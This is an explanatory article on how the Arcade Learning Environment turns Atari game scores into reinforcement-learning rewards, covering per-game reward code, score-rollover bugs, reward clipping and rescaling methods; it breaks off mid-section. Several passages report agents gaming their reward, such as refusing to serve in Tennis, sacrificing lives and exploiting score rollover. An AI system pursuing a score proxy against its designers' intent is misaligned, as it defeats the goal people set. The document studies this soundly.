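# Game scores as task definitions in the Arcade Learning Environment

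## What the Arcade Learning Environment is and why a score stands for the task

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is free software that lets computer programs play games written for the Atari 2600, a home video game console from 1977. Researchers use it mostly to test reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. In ALE, the reward is normally the change in the game's score, so a program that gains ten points receives a reward of ten. So when a paper reports that a program is good at an Atari game, it means that the program gets a lot of points.

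*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software and explained the choice of such an old machine. The console has a 1.19 MHz processor and 128 bytes of working memory, and a game cartridge typically holds 2 to 4 kilobytes. The screen is 160 pixels wide and 210 high, and the joystick and its single button allow 18 different actions. A modern computer can simulate the console at up to 6,000 frames per second, a hundred times the original speed, which is important for programs that need millions of frames of practice. Yet companies wrote over 500 games for the console, in many genres, and people found them hard enough to keep buying them for more than a decade.

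ALE runs its games on Stella, an open-source emulator (a program that reproduces the console's hardware in software). It adds a layer on top of Stella that uses rules written separately for each game to extract the player's score and whether the game is over. Together with the screen image, this information turns every supported game into a reinforcement-learning problem with the same inputs and outputs.

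Bellemare and colleagues wanted to measure what they called general competency, the ability of one method to handle many tasks it wasn't tailored to. A handful of test problems cannot show this, since researchers will tune their method to them. They asked for tasks that are varied, interesting enough to represent problems met in practice, and made by an independent party. They also proposed a test procedure, tuning their own learning methods on five games and then running them on 50 others drawn at random from 123 suitable titles. One method, which tried to detect objects on the screen, did reasonably well on the five games but much worse on the rest, the kind of failure the procedure was meant to expose. "General" here describes the learning method and its settings. Agents in this tradition usually learn each game from scratch, and an agent trained on one game has no particular skill at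 the next.

ALE is still heavily used. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) calls it the most-used reinforcement-learning benchmark, and *AtariBench* (2026) uses it to test models that combine vision and language. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026) record a new version in May 2026. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) reports that many researchers consider ALE saturated because further gains in score have become hard to get, but *JAXtari* maintains that it is far from solved.

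### Reinforcement learning through one game

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, fires torpedoes at enemies, picks up divers, and has to return to the surface before the air runs out. The program that plays is the *agent*. At each step it receives the current screen and chooses an action, and ALE returns the next screen and a *reward*, the points gained since the previous step. The reward is zero at most steps. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which assigns a probability to every action in every situation. An *episode* is one run of play from a reset to an end signal. In Seaquest, an episode ends naturally when the player loses the last submarine.

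The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. With no further adjustments it equals the final score. During training, however, most agents maximize a discounted version, in which a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose a hit earns 20 points and the torpedo takes two seconds to arrive. An agent that chooses an action every four frames makes 15 choices a second, so the points arrive 30 steps after firing. With the discount factor γ at 0.99, a common setting, the hit is worth 20 × 0.99³⁰, or about 14.8 points, at the moment of firing. Published scores are undiscounted sums.

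A *value function* estimates the return an agent can expect from a given point onwards. The most important version for Atari is the action value Q(s, a), the expected return if the agent takes action a in situation s and continues from there. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) plots its agent's estimates over 30 frames of Seaquest. The predicted value jumped when an enemy appeared at the edge of the screen, because hitting it would earn points. The value peaked as the torpedo was about to strike and fell back to roughly its old level once the enemy was gone.

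An agent that knew the correct action values for the best possible play would only have to pick the action with the highest one. Q-learning is a method for approaching those values through practice. After every step the algorithm compares its old estimate Q(s, a) with a target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in it. Suppose the estimate for firing was 12, the step brought no points, and the best action in the new situation has an estimate of 15. The target is then 0 + 0.99 × 15 = 14.85, and the algorithm moves the estimate of 12 some way towards it. Step by step, these updates spread the value of a hit back to the actions that led up to it. If the episode ends at that step, there is no new situation and the target is r alone, so the choice of where an episode ends also determines where future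 points stop counting.

A game has far too many possible screens for a table of such estimates. Mnih and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network and called the result a deep Q-network, or DQN. The network took the last four frames as input, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and output one estimate per action. Because neighbouring frames look alike, the algorithm stored its recent experience and trained on random samples from it. To explore, it chose every action at random at first, then gradually fewer, down to one in ten. The team used the same network design for seven games and the same settings for all but Space Invaders, where an agent that looked only at every fourth frame could not see the blinking lasers. DQN averaged 168 points in Breakout, where a practised human player scored 31, and 1,705 in Seaquest, where the human scored 28,010. A 2015 version played 49 games, and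 hundreds of papers used ALE in the years that followed.

Mnih and colleagues stress that the network learned only from the video, the reward, the end signals and the set of possible actions, "just as a human player would." The comparison is slightly inexact, because a person playing Seaquest has probably read the manual, and in any case knows what a diver is and why one might want to rescue him. The network had no such knowledge, and its only information about the goal of the game came from the points and the end signals.

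### The reward hypothesis

This arrangement rests on the reward hypothesis, which the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton proposed in 2004. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single number received over time. By convention, the formal description of a problem includes the reward function, along with the possible situations, the actions and the rules by which one situation leads to another. The agent's job is to collect that reward, and the formalism does not address whether it is the right one.

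Is the hypothesis true? Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out the conditions under which it holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. Four of their conditions come from the classical theory of rational choice:

- For any two options, the goal ranks one above the other or rates them equal.
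- The rankings never run in a circle.
- Mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison leaves the ranking as it was.
- For any option ranked between two others, some gamble on the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one.

These four already guarantee a numerical utility for whole histories. A reward that depends only on the latest step needs a fifth condition, about time. Put the same step t in front of two possible futures, and the strength of preference between them must change by a factor γ(t) which does not depend on what the futures are. Bowling and colleagues prove that a goal meets all five conditions exactly when its utility can take the form

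u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where h is the rest of the history. This is the discounted return again, with a discount that may vary from step to step.

Some goals do not meet these conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas and points out that a reward function cannot express a goal whose parts cannot be compared or have no common scale. A game score imposes a common scale. In Seaquest, it sets the value of sinking an enemy relative to rescuing a diver, whether or not a player would agree with that weighting.

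The more important limit for ALE would remain even if every goal met all five conditions. The theorem shows that a suitable reward exists for such a goal, but it does not guarantee that a game's score is that reward. In an Atari experiment, researchers start with a number that a games company put on the screen decades ago and treat maximizing it as the goal. Bowling and colleagues consider the case in which a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent does the maximizing, but ALE also involves a third party, the game's author, who never had a learning algorithm in mind.

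### The case for the score, and a warning

That third party's involvement is also the best argument for using the score. Researchers who invent their own test problems can shape them, knowingly or not, to suit the method they hope to promote. The designers of Atari games could not have done so. Castro stresses that professionals designed the games for people to enjoy, whereas reinforcement-learning researchers built many of the newer test suites, which carry their biases. The games also already supply the score, so no human judge is needed. Dozens of games have a score in some form, so one program can play them all through one interface. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes DQN's persuasiveness to this, since success with the same design on many games is more convincing than success on one hand-made task. Players were also competing for points before researchers took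 an interest in them, which makes it natural to compare a program's score with a person's.

Castro also expects independent design to guard against faulty reward functions, but this argument seems weaker. Independence keeps the experimenter from rigging the test, though it does not make the score a faithful measure of what the game is about. A game's author wrote the scoring for human players. Unlike a learning algorithm, they understood the aim from the picture on the box and would get bored if they repeated the same high-scoring behavior for hours.

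Signs of trouble appeared in the first experiments by Bellemare and colleagues. Learning agents beat simple fixed strategies in 40 of 55 games, but in some of the others, including Tennis and Double Dunk, the best recorded policy was to do nothing. That policy scored best because it never lost a point, while the learning agents seldom won any.

Five years later, several of the same people reviewed how the field was using their software. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) calls the score a natural measure of performance but warns that it "is not necessarily an indicator of AI progress." It notes that in some games an agent can do best by circling for small rewards while ignoring what people would consider the main goal. The paper still uses the score as its measure because everyone else was using it. That is a reasonable basis for comparing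 algorithms, but a poor one for concluding that the algorithm with more points has understood more of the game, which is the inference the paper warns against.

### From a game to a published number

Researchers make many decisions in turning a game into a figure in a results table. First, someone has to write code that finds the score in the console's memory and turns changes in it into rewards. The experimenter then usually rescales the rewards, since one game awards single points and another awards thousands, and picks a discount factor for training. The experimenter also decides whether an episode ends at the first lost life or at the end of the game, and sets a time limit for games that would otherwise go on forever. The original console had no source of randomness, so an agent can earn a high score by memorizing one long sequence of button presses, and most experimenters add some randomness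 to prevent this. Last, they summarize many episodes in dozens of games in a few figures, often by comparing the agent's scores with a human player's.

Machado and colleagues found that papers often compared results without regard to such differences. Castro urges researchers to state these choices explicitly because they change the mathematical problem the agent faces, and therefore what counts as solving it. The final score does not show how the agent played. To learn that, researchers have to watch the games, or change something in them and see whether the agent can still cope.

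## Reading a reward out of each game

ALE's developers have already made the first of these choices for most experimenters. Each game stores its score in different bytes of the console's memory, and the part of ALE that Bellemare and colleagues call the game-handling layer reads those bytes.

Docs.rs' *ale-sys 0.1.2*, a package for using ALE from the Rust programming language, includes a copy of this code, with a separate pair of files for each game. Each pair must supply the reward for the latest step and signal when the game has ended. The standard reward is the new score minus the previous one, but this rule suits some games better than others.

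### Pong, Space Invaders and Skiing

In Pong, according to the Farama Foundation's documentation, the agent gains a point when the ball passes the opponent's paddle and loses one when the ball passes its own. The game itself only adds points, keeping a separate count for each player, and the first to reach 21 wins. ALE's code subtracts the opponent's count from the agent's and uses the difference as the score, so a point for the opponent becomes a reward of −1.

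This is a sensible choice, but the code could instead have given a single reward for winning the match. Suppose one agent wins every match 21–19, for a return of 2 each time. Another wins six matches in ten by 21–5 and loses the other four 15–21, so its average return is 0.6 × 16 − 0.4 × 6 = 7.2. The second agent is much better by ALE's measure, but a reward for winning would rank the first higher.

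Space Invaders has a single score, which suits the standard rule better. The game stores it as decimal digits, and the code converts them into an ordinary number and subtracts the previous reading. The counter has only four digits and returns to zero after 9,999. Since nothing in the game takes points away, the code treats any fall in the score as a wrap-around and adds 10,000 to the difference. This allowed Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) to report a score of 24,183 in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, although the game cannot display a number that high.

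Skiing has no points. The player races down a slalom course against the clock, and every missed gate adds five seconds. The Farama Foundation writes that "seconds are your only rewards". Because a lower time is better, ALE's code subtracts the new time from the previous one, reversing the usual order, so the rewards are negative. The code counts time in hundredths of a second, so an agent that chooses an action every four frames receives a reward of about −7 per step from elapsed time alone.

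The published scores are easier to understand as times. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) list a score of −4,336 for the average human in *First return, then explore*, or about 43 seconds including penalties. The best earlier algorithm they found scored −10,386, or 104 seconds. Their own method, Go-Explore, which remembers promising situations and returns to them before exploring further, took 37 seconds.

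Part of the difficulty comes from the form of the reward. A neural network's value estimates normally start near zero, while the true return at the start of a Skiing run is minus several thousand. In *Return-based Scaling*, Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021) found that the average estimate could take 500 million frames to become accurate. When they started the estimates at a suitable negative value instead, their agent passed human level within 2 billion frames, while Agent57, an earlier agent, had needed 78 billion. These were preliminary experiments with three runs per setting, but the gap is large for a change that gave the agent no information about how to ski.

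### What the points leave out

Losing a life usually doesn't reduce the score, so a life affects the return only through the points it may later help the agent earn. An agent can therefore benefit from giving one up. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores a maze of rooms full of keys and traps, one version of Go-Explore learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to return to a room's entrance more quickly.

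This habit caused a problem because of a fault in ALE. Ecoffet and colleagues explain that ALE's version of the game does not let a player on the last life move on to the next level, though the original game does. Their agent often reached the treasure room at the end of a level on its last life and could go no further. For that version of the method, they avoided the fault by ending the episode at the first death.

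The end signal doesn't distinguish success from failure either. In Pong, it follows both a 21–0 win and a 0–21 defeat, and only the earlier rewards indicate which occurred. Reaching a new level likewise earns no reward unless the game's designers attached points to it.

Frostbite's designers gave a bonus for finishing a level. The player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo, and each landing on a white floe adds a block. Delfosse and colleagues list the scoring rules: a landing earns 10 points times the current level, and entering the finished igloo earns 160 points times the level for each of its 15 blocks. On the first level, that makes 150 points for building the igloo and 2,400 for entering it, so an agent trained to maximize score has a strong incentive to finish levels. ALE does not add such a bonus to games that lack one.

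River Raid is more complicated. The player flies a plane up a river and gradually runs out of fuel. Shooting a fuel container earns points immediately, while flying over it refills the tank and prolongs the game. Toromanoff and colleagues report that general-purpose agents did not recognize the containers as worth collecting and died quickly. They attribute this to missing background knowledge. A person can work out the connection without points, from the word FUEL on the container and the gauge at the bottom of the screen.

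The final score does reward refuelling, because a plane that stays in the air meets more targets, but those points come later. Most agents train on discounted returns, and the delay can make shooting the container worth more to them than refuelling. Suppose that shooting the container earns 80 points, that the tank would otherwise run dry in 20 seconds, and that refuelling adds 30 seconds of flight at 20 points a second. Without discounting, refuelling is worth 600 points and shooting 80. With 15 actions a second and a discount factor of 0.99, the extra flight begins 300 steps after the choice, and its 600 points are worth only about 6 when the agent chooses. An agent that understood the fuel gauge perfectly would still shoot the container. Missing knowledge may well explain what Toromanoff and colleagues saw, but supplying it might not be enough to make an agent refuel.

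### When doing nothing scores best

In ALE's first benchmark, doing nothing beat the learning agents in Tennis, Journey Escape and the basketball game Double Dunk. Bellemare and colleagues had included a policy that repeats one action for the whole episode, and for each game they kept the result of the best action.

The arithmetic is easiest to see in Tennis. Suppose that the agent wins each point with probability p, for a reward of +1, and otherwise loses it, for a reward of −1. The expected reward from playing a point is

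p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

which is negative whenever p is below one half. A beginner who wins one point in ten expects to lose 0.8 per point, or about 19 over 24 points. The game waits for the player to serve, however, and an agent that never serves keeps a score of zero. Refusing to serve is therefore the better policy for anyone who wins fewer than half the points. That includes most people: the average human scores in Ecoffet and colleagues' table are −8 in Tennis and −16 in Double Dunk, so an agent that refuses to play beats the average human at both.

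The score still ranks good play far above refusal. The same table lists earlier algorithms with 23 points in each game. Refusal is a problem because a learning agent starts out weak. Bellemare and colleagues point out that winning a point in Tennis takes fairly elaborate behavior, whereas very simple behavior is enough to avoid losing one. Once the agent stops serving, it also stops getting the experience it could use to learn to return the ball. Its occasional random actions may still start a rally, but it will probably lose that rally, which confirms its low estimate of the value of serving.

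Toromanoff and colleagues describe the same problem in Pitfall, where random exploration brings many more penalties than rewards. The designers of ALE added an optional time limit because a game of Tennis without a serve would never end, but Toromanoff and colleagues argue that agents learn to do nothing even with the limit. This seems right, since an agent that does nothing still scores zero when the episode is cut off. A penalty for delay would change the incentive, as it does in Skiing, where the clock keeps running while the skier stands still. The designers of Tennis didn't need such a penalty because the people who bought the game presumably wanted to play.

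An agent can also do nothing by accident. The Farama Foundation warns that a few games stay frozen until the player presses a button, with no reward and no end to the episode. In Breakout, an agent that hasn't learned to press Fire can fill its stored experience with identical, useless steps. Toromanoff and colleagues don't count this as a bug because they think a general agent should learn to start the game.

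### Scores that roll over

The problem corrected in Space Invaders also affects games with longer counters, such as Asterix, which has six digits. If the counter stands at 999,950 and the agent gains 100 points, the screen shows 50. Without a correction, the agent receives a reward of 50 − 999,950 = −999,900 for gaining those points.

Each time the score counter rolls over, the final result loses one million points. An agent that earns 1,050,000 points gets a published score of 50,000, far below a weaker agent that earned 900,000. Toromanoff and colleagues discovered this while testing Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN. Its scores in Asterix climbed to a million and then fell to seemingly random lower values, because it was playing almost perfectly and rolling the counter over many times before it died.

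They saw the same pattern in the published Asterix results of the original Rainbow and of Ape-X, another descendant of DQN. Comparing two such agents in Asterix is close to meaningless, because the remainder after the last rollover decides which looks better. They also found the fault in Video Pinball and Defender.

Rainbow could play on regardless because it trained on rewards clipped at −1 and +1, so losing a million points counted the same as losing one. Agents that train on the full rewards receive the full penalty. Schaul and colleagues compared their own scaling method in Asterix with Pop-Art, an older method that adjusts to recent returns. Pop-Art's performance collapsed repeatedly, while theirs, which uses statistics from all of training, stayed stable. They also note that the best policy under this reward is to score up to the last step before the reset and then stop.

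Go-Explore's results suggest that this happens in more games than researchers have described. Its exploration phase searches for the sequence of actions with the highest final score, and Ecoffet and colleagues list the averages over five runs:

| Game | Average best score |
|---|---:|
| Asterix | 999,500 |
| Road Runner | 999,900 |
| Q*bert | 999,975 |
| Frostbite | 999,990 |
| Yars' Revenge | 999,998 |
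| Video Pinball | 999,999 |

The scores in all six games stop just below a million, probably because the next gain sends the counter back to zero and the search keeps the highest reading. The games are so different that they are unlikely to all run out of points there.

For Montezuma's Revenge, Ecoffet and colleagues gave one version of Go-Explore extra information about the game, such as the agent's position and the keys it held, and corrected the score rollover in their copy of ALE. Their agents averaged 1,731,645 points, compared with a human world record of 1.2 million. Without the correction, ALE would have reported a game with that score as 731,645, below the human record.

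The error is easy to detect. Toromanoff and colleagues recommend logging every large negative reward. In the 61 games they tested, they found no genuine reward below −1,000, so anything lower is almost certainly a rollover. This threshold would also catch a five-digit counter, which loses only 100,000 when it wraps. They suggest ignoring the false reward, but adding the missing million back is slightly better because it preserves the points the agent earned on that step. Readers who have only a learning curve can look for scores that rise to just under a million and then scatter below it.

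A newer version of ALE may still have the problem. A falling score means a rollover in Space Invaders but an ordinary setback in Pong, so each game's file has to be fixed separately. Two years after Toromanoff and colleagues described the fault, Ecoffet and colleagues were patching their own copy of ALE and Schaul and colleagues were working around it. The surest check is to let a strong agent pass the score limit on the installed version and look at the reward for that step.

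### Are the games free of experimenter's bias?

Bellemare and colleagues chose independently made games to avoid what they called experimenter's bias. In 2026, Delfosse and colleagues still described Atari as "inherently free" of it.

That is true of the mazes, the enemies and the number of points for each target, but less true of the reward. Bellemare and colleagues state that anyone adding a game to ALE has to write its reward and termination functions. The same files also contain a judgement about the controls, in the form of an optional "minimal" set of actions for each game. In its *Environment Specifications*, the Farama Foundation asks researchers to report whether they used this set, because it can affect performance a great deal. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, the set has differed between software versions for some games, which caused trouble for someone trying to reproduce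 a result in Breakout.

JAXtari, the software that Delfosse and colleagues present in the same paper, gives researchers control over still more of the game. The team rewrote the games for modern graphics processors, including the scoring rules and the conditions for ending a game, rather than running the original cartridges. To check the new code, they had one language model extract the rules from ALE's documentation and the original manuals, and another compare those rules with the code. People then played the old and new versions side by side.

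In Frostbite, this procedure revealed a rule missing from the extracted description. Reversing the direction of a floe normally removes a block from the igloo, but it doesn't once the igloo is complete. The original game also works this way. This careful checking was necessary because the manual and the documentation do not fully specify the game.

The reward code gives researchers little room to favor their own methods, because it mostly follows the number on the screen and applies the same rules to everyone using the same version of ALE. But the reward does not always come straight from the game's designers. ALE's developers decided to subtract the opponent's points in Pong, and the penalty of a million in Asterix comes from their code rather than the cartridge. These decisions can change which agent comes out ahead. If they had rewarded Pong matches won instead of points, the agent that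 wins every match 21–19 would beat the one that wins six in ten by a wide margin.

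## Rescaling and discounting the score for training

Most experimenters change ALE's rewards before the agent learns from them, because an algorithm tuned for games with small rewards often fails on games with large ones. They still report results in the original points, so they usually evaluate an agent on a different quantity from the one it was trained on.

### Why raw scores are hard to learn from

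A neural network learns through many small corrections to its weights. After each prediction, the algorithm computes a gradient, which gives the direction and amount each weight should change to reduce the error. It then multiplies the gradient by a fixed step size to get the correction. If the gradients are tiny, the network barely learns, and if they are huge, a single correction can wreck what it had learned.

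Gradients grow with the size of the rewards. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) showed in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that the gradients for a linear final layer grow in proportion to the values the network has to predict. The gradients for the layers below grow with the square of those values, because they depend on both the error and the final-layer weights, which also grow. Doubling every reward therefore quadruples the gradients for the lower layers. A point in Pong is worth 1 and the most valuable ghost in Ms. Pac-Man is worth 1,600, and multiplying every reward by 1,600 would make those gradients about 2.6 million times larger.

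The same team measured the typical gradient size in each of 57 games while training Double DQN, a version of DQN that chooses the next action with one network and evaluates it with an older copy. With raw rewards, these sizes varied by a factor of more than a million across 95% of the games. No single step size can work over such a range. Choosing a separate one for each game would help, but it would mean giving up testing one method with the same settings on every game.

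The scale can also change within a game. Schaul and colleagues point out that it depends on the size and frequency of rewards, the length of episodes and the agent's discount factor. As an agent improves, it will reach larger rewards and survive longer, so a step size that suited its first million frames may not work later in training.

### What clipping does to the task

Mnih and colleagues trained the first DQN with clipped rewards, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, and leaving zeros unchanged. Later code often cuts rewards off at −1 and +1 instead, which gives the same result in Atari because scores change by whole points. The team tested the trained agents on the real scores. Clipping made it easier to use one step size for every game, but they warned that it could hurt the agent, "since it cannot differentiate between rewards of different magnitude."

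With clipped rewards, the agent maximizes

clip(r₁) + γ clip(r₂) + γ² clip(r₃) + …

When positive rewards are set to 1 and negative rewards to −1, their undiscounted sum is the number of steps on which the agent gains points minus the number on which it loses them. The agent therefore learns to score often, regardless of how many points it gains each time. Pong is unaffected because its rewards are already −1, 0 or 1.

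In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze and can briefly turn on the ghosts that chase her. According to van Hasselt and Hessel (2018), in *Preserving Outputs Precisely while Adaptively Rescaling Targets*, a pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1,600. (The 2016 paper gives 25 for a pellet, which would not change the outcome here.) Suppose the agent can spend its next ten steps either eating five pellets, one every second step, or catching a ghost worth 200 points on the tenth step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the options compare as follows:

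| Option | Points | Discounted points | Discounted clipped reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Five pellets | 50 | 47.1 | 4.7 |
| One ghost | 200 | 180.9 | 0.9 |

An agent trained on the real points should chase the ghost, while one trained on clipped rewards should eat the pellets, even if the ghost were worth 1,600 points.

The clipped agent's indifference to ghosts comes from clipping and discounting together. The pellets will still be there after the chase, but the agent will reach each of them ten steps later. If there is a long supply of pellets ahead, this delay lowers the discounted return by as much as the first five pellets are worth, which is again 4.7. Without discounting, the delay would not lower the return, and the ghost would be worth catching for its single extra reward.

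Van Hasselt and Hessel describe the same difference in trained agents. The agent trained with clipped rewards ate pellets and left the ghosts alone, while the agent trained with unclipped rewards chased the ghosts and scored more.

Bowling is a worse case, because clipping favors play that a human bowler would consider incompetent. Toromanoff and colleagues found that their agent learned to avoid strikes and spares. They say that ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, so the agent gets more clipped reward by knocking the pins down one by one. With two balls in each of ten frames, an agent that hit one pin with every ball would score 20 points and have an undiscounted clipped return of 20, while a perfect game would score 300 points and have a clipped return of 1.

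Published scores in Bowling are correspondingly poor. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) lists 30.0 for Rainbow and 17.6 for Ape-X, both trained on clipped rewards, and 35.2 for random play. The paper's own agent, trained on the real points, scored 216.3, well above the average human's 161. But that agent also learned from an expert player's recorded games, so clipping does not account for the whole gap. Van Hasselt and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, since they changed little except the treatment of rewards. Their agent scored 68.1 with clipping and 102.1 without it. Clipping probably lowers Bowling scores a lot, but even their unclipped agent scored below the average human.

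Schaul and colleagues name Skiing as another game that clipping can make impossible to solve. This is probably because the running clock already makes the reward negative at every step, and clipping turns it into −1. If the penalty for a missed gate arrives on one of those steps, the clipped reward is still −1. An agent trained on clipped rewards therefore has an incentive to reach the bottom quickly but not to pass through the gates.

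### Normalizing instead of clipping: Pop-Art

Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to keep the real rewards and adjust the learning to their scale. Their method, Pop-Art, keeps running statistics of the targets that the network is learning to predict. For each new target Y, it updates an average μ and an average square ν with a small step size β:

μ ← (1 − β)μ + βY

ν ← (1 − β)ν + βY²

σ² = ν − μ²

The network then learns to predict the normalized target (Y − μ)/σ, which has a mean of about 0 and a typical size of about 1 in any game. Each new target updates μ and σ before the network learns from it, so a sudden huge reward also raises the σ that divides it. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove that the magnitude of a normalized target is at most √((1 − β)/β), however large the reward. For β = 0.0001, this limit is just under 100.

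Normalization alone creates a new problem. To recover a prediction in real points, the algorithm multiplies the network's output by σ and adds μ, so every change in these statistics changes all the predictions, including those that were already right. Pop-Art prevents this by adjusting the final layer at the same moment. If h(x) stands for the output of the layers below, the prediction for a situation x is

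Q(x) = σ(w·h(x) + b) + μ

where w and b are the weights and the offset of the final layer. When the statistics change to μ′ and σ′, the algorithm sets

w′ = (σ/σ′)w

b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

and the prediction remains what it was. Suppose μ is 10, σ is 5 and the network's normalized output is 2, which stands for 20 points. A large reward then moves μ to 50 and σ to 100. Without the adjustment, an output of 2 would now stand for 250 points. With it, the output becomes (5 × 2 + 10 − 50)/100 = −0.3, and 100 × (−0.3) + 50 is still 20.

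The team then trained Double DQN on 57 games with Pop-Art in place of clipping. The gradients stayed within two orders of magnitude across 95% of the games, compared with almost four under clipping. After 200 million frames, the Pop-Art agent scored at least as well as the clipped one in 32 of the 57 games. On a scale where random play is 0% and a human reference is 100%, the median difference was 0.4% and the mean 34%, both in Pop-Art's favor.

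These averages hide much larger changes in single games:

| Game | Random play | Clipped | Pop-Art |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Centipede | 2,091 | 5,409 | 49,066 |
| Gopher | 258 | 14,841 | 56,218 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 2,711 | 4,964 |
| Time Pilot | 3,568 | 8,339 | 4,870 |
| Video Pinball | 16,257 | 309,942 | 56,287 |
| Star Gunner | 664 | 60,142 | 589 |

The agent trained on the real points ended up slightly below random play in Star Gunner, Wizard of Wor and Chopper Command. The median difference was near zero, so the experiment supports the claim that researchers can drop clipping without losing performance overall, but not the claim that agents generally score better when they train on the real points.

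The most interesting of these losses is in Time Pilot, where the player flies a plane through levels that each contain a mothership. The Pop-Art agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything else that moved. Most people would say the Pop-Art agent played better, but it scored 4,870 points and the clipped agent scored 8,339.

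Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor of 0.99 used to train both agents, which made them consider only about the next dozen seconds. Over that period the mothership looks like the best target, but over a whole game the clipped agent's safer, more uniform style scores more. If they are right, the Pop-Art agent did well on the discounted reward it was trained on, but that reward covered too little of the game.

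Normalization becomes more important when one network has to learn many games at once, because the games with large scores can otherwise dominate training. Van Hasselt and Hessel report training a single network on all 57 games with IMPALA, an agent that collects experience on many machines in parallel. With raw rewards, the network achieved almost nothing. With clipping, its median score was around 60% of the way from random play to the human reference, and with Pop-Art it rose above that reference.

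### Return-based scaling

Schaul and colleagues leave the targets alone and rescale the error. In Q-learning, the error is the difference between the target and the old estimate:

δ = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

They divide it by a number σ, calculated from everything the agent has experienced so far:

σ² = Var(r) + Var(γ) × E(G²)

Var(r) is the variance of the rewards and E(G²) is the average squared return. The discount factor has a variance because it counts as zero on the last step of an episode, when no future reward remains. In episodes of 1,000 steps, that variance is about 0.001. The formula estimates the size of the errors early in training. Scaling all errors in a game by the same positive factor doesn't change the relative value of a pellet and a ghost.

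The method made no meaningful difference to an ordinary agent's scores. Schaul and colleagues attribute this to Adam, a widely used training procedure that already scales each weight's correction according to its recent gradients. Adam therefore handles part of the problem that clipping solved in 2013. The method did help a great deal in an agent with ten output heads, each learning a different version of the return. Without rescaling, the heads with the largest errors dominated the training of the shared layers.

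### Logarithms, square roots and symlog

Another family of methods compresses large rewards more than small ones. The simplest version replaces each reward r with sign(r) × ln(|r| + 1). A pellet then counts as 2.4 and a ghost worth 200 points as 5.3, so the agent can tell them apart, unlike a clipped agent. But the five pellets from the earlier example now add up to 12.0, which is more than the ghost and even more than a ghost worth 1,600 points, which counts as 7.4. Taking the logarithm of each reward preserves the order of single rewards but can change the order of their sums, which the agent is trying to maximize.

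Pohlen and colleagues avoid this by compressing the value estimates and leaving the rewards as they are. They use the function

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

with ε = 0.01. The network stores h(Q) in place of Q. To compute a target, the algorithm converts the stored estimate of the future back into real points, adds the real reward, and compresses the result:

h(r + γ h⁻¹(max Q̃(s′, a′)))

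Here Q̃ is the compressed estimate and h⁻¹ undoes the compression:

h⁻¹(z) = sign(z)(((√(1 + 4ε(|z| + 1 + ε)) − 1)/(2ε))² − 1)

The addition uses real points, so five pellets are again worth less than a ghost. Pohlen and colleagues prove that in a game without randomness, the compressed values converge to h applied to the true values. Because h is always increasing, the compression doesn't change which action has the highest value.

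The proof does not apply to games with randomness, because the average of compressed values is not the compressed average. Suppose one action brings 100 points for certain and another brings 225 points half of the time and nothing otherwise. The gamble is worth 112.5 points on average. After compression, the certain option is worth 10.05 and the gamble is worth half of 16.28, or 8.14, so the agent takes the certain 100 points. The transformation makes the agent more cautious about gains than the score justifies. This is a concern in current experiments because most researchers deliberately add randomness to ALE.

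The estimates may also fail to converge. Pohlen and colleagues show that repeated updates bring them to a fixed solution whenever γ is below 1/(L × L′), where L and L′ are the steepest slopes of h and of its inverse. With ε = 0.01 these are 0.51 and 100, so the guarantee only covers discount factors below about 0.02. They trained with 0.999 and acknowledge the gap. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, mention that replacing h with a logarithm would lose even this guarantee, since the slope of its inverse grows without limit. That is correct, but it is a weak reason to prefer the square root, because the guarantee doesn't cover any discount factor used in Atari.

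The practical evidence for the square root is better. Pohlen and colleagues' agent beat the average human in 40 of 42 games, and it did significantly worse when they replaced the square root with Pop-Art. They suspect that their set-up put Pop-Art at a disadvantage, because the expert's recorded games contained large rewards from the start, before Pop-Art's running statistics had adapted. Dann and Thangarajah report that the square root has since become the dominant way to train Atari agents, including R2D2 and Agent57, on unclipped rewards.

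Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, return to the logarithm in a form that avoids the trouble with sums. Their agent, DreamerV3, learns a model that predicts how the game will continue, and practises inside those predictions. It uses the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) ln(|x| + 1)

and its inverse

symexp(x) = sign(x)(exp(|x|) − 1)

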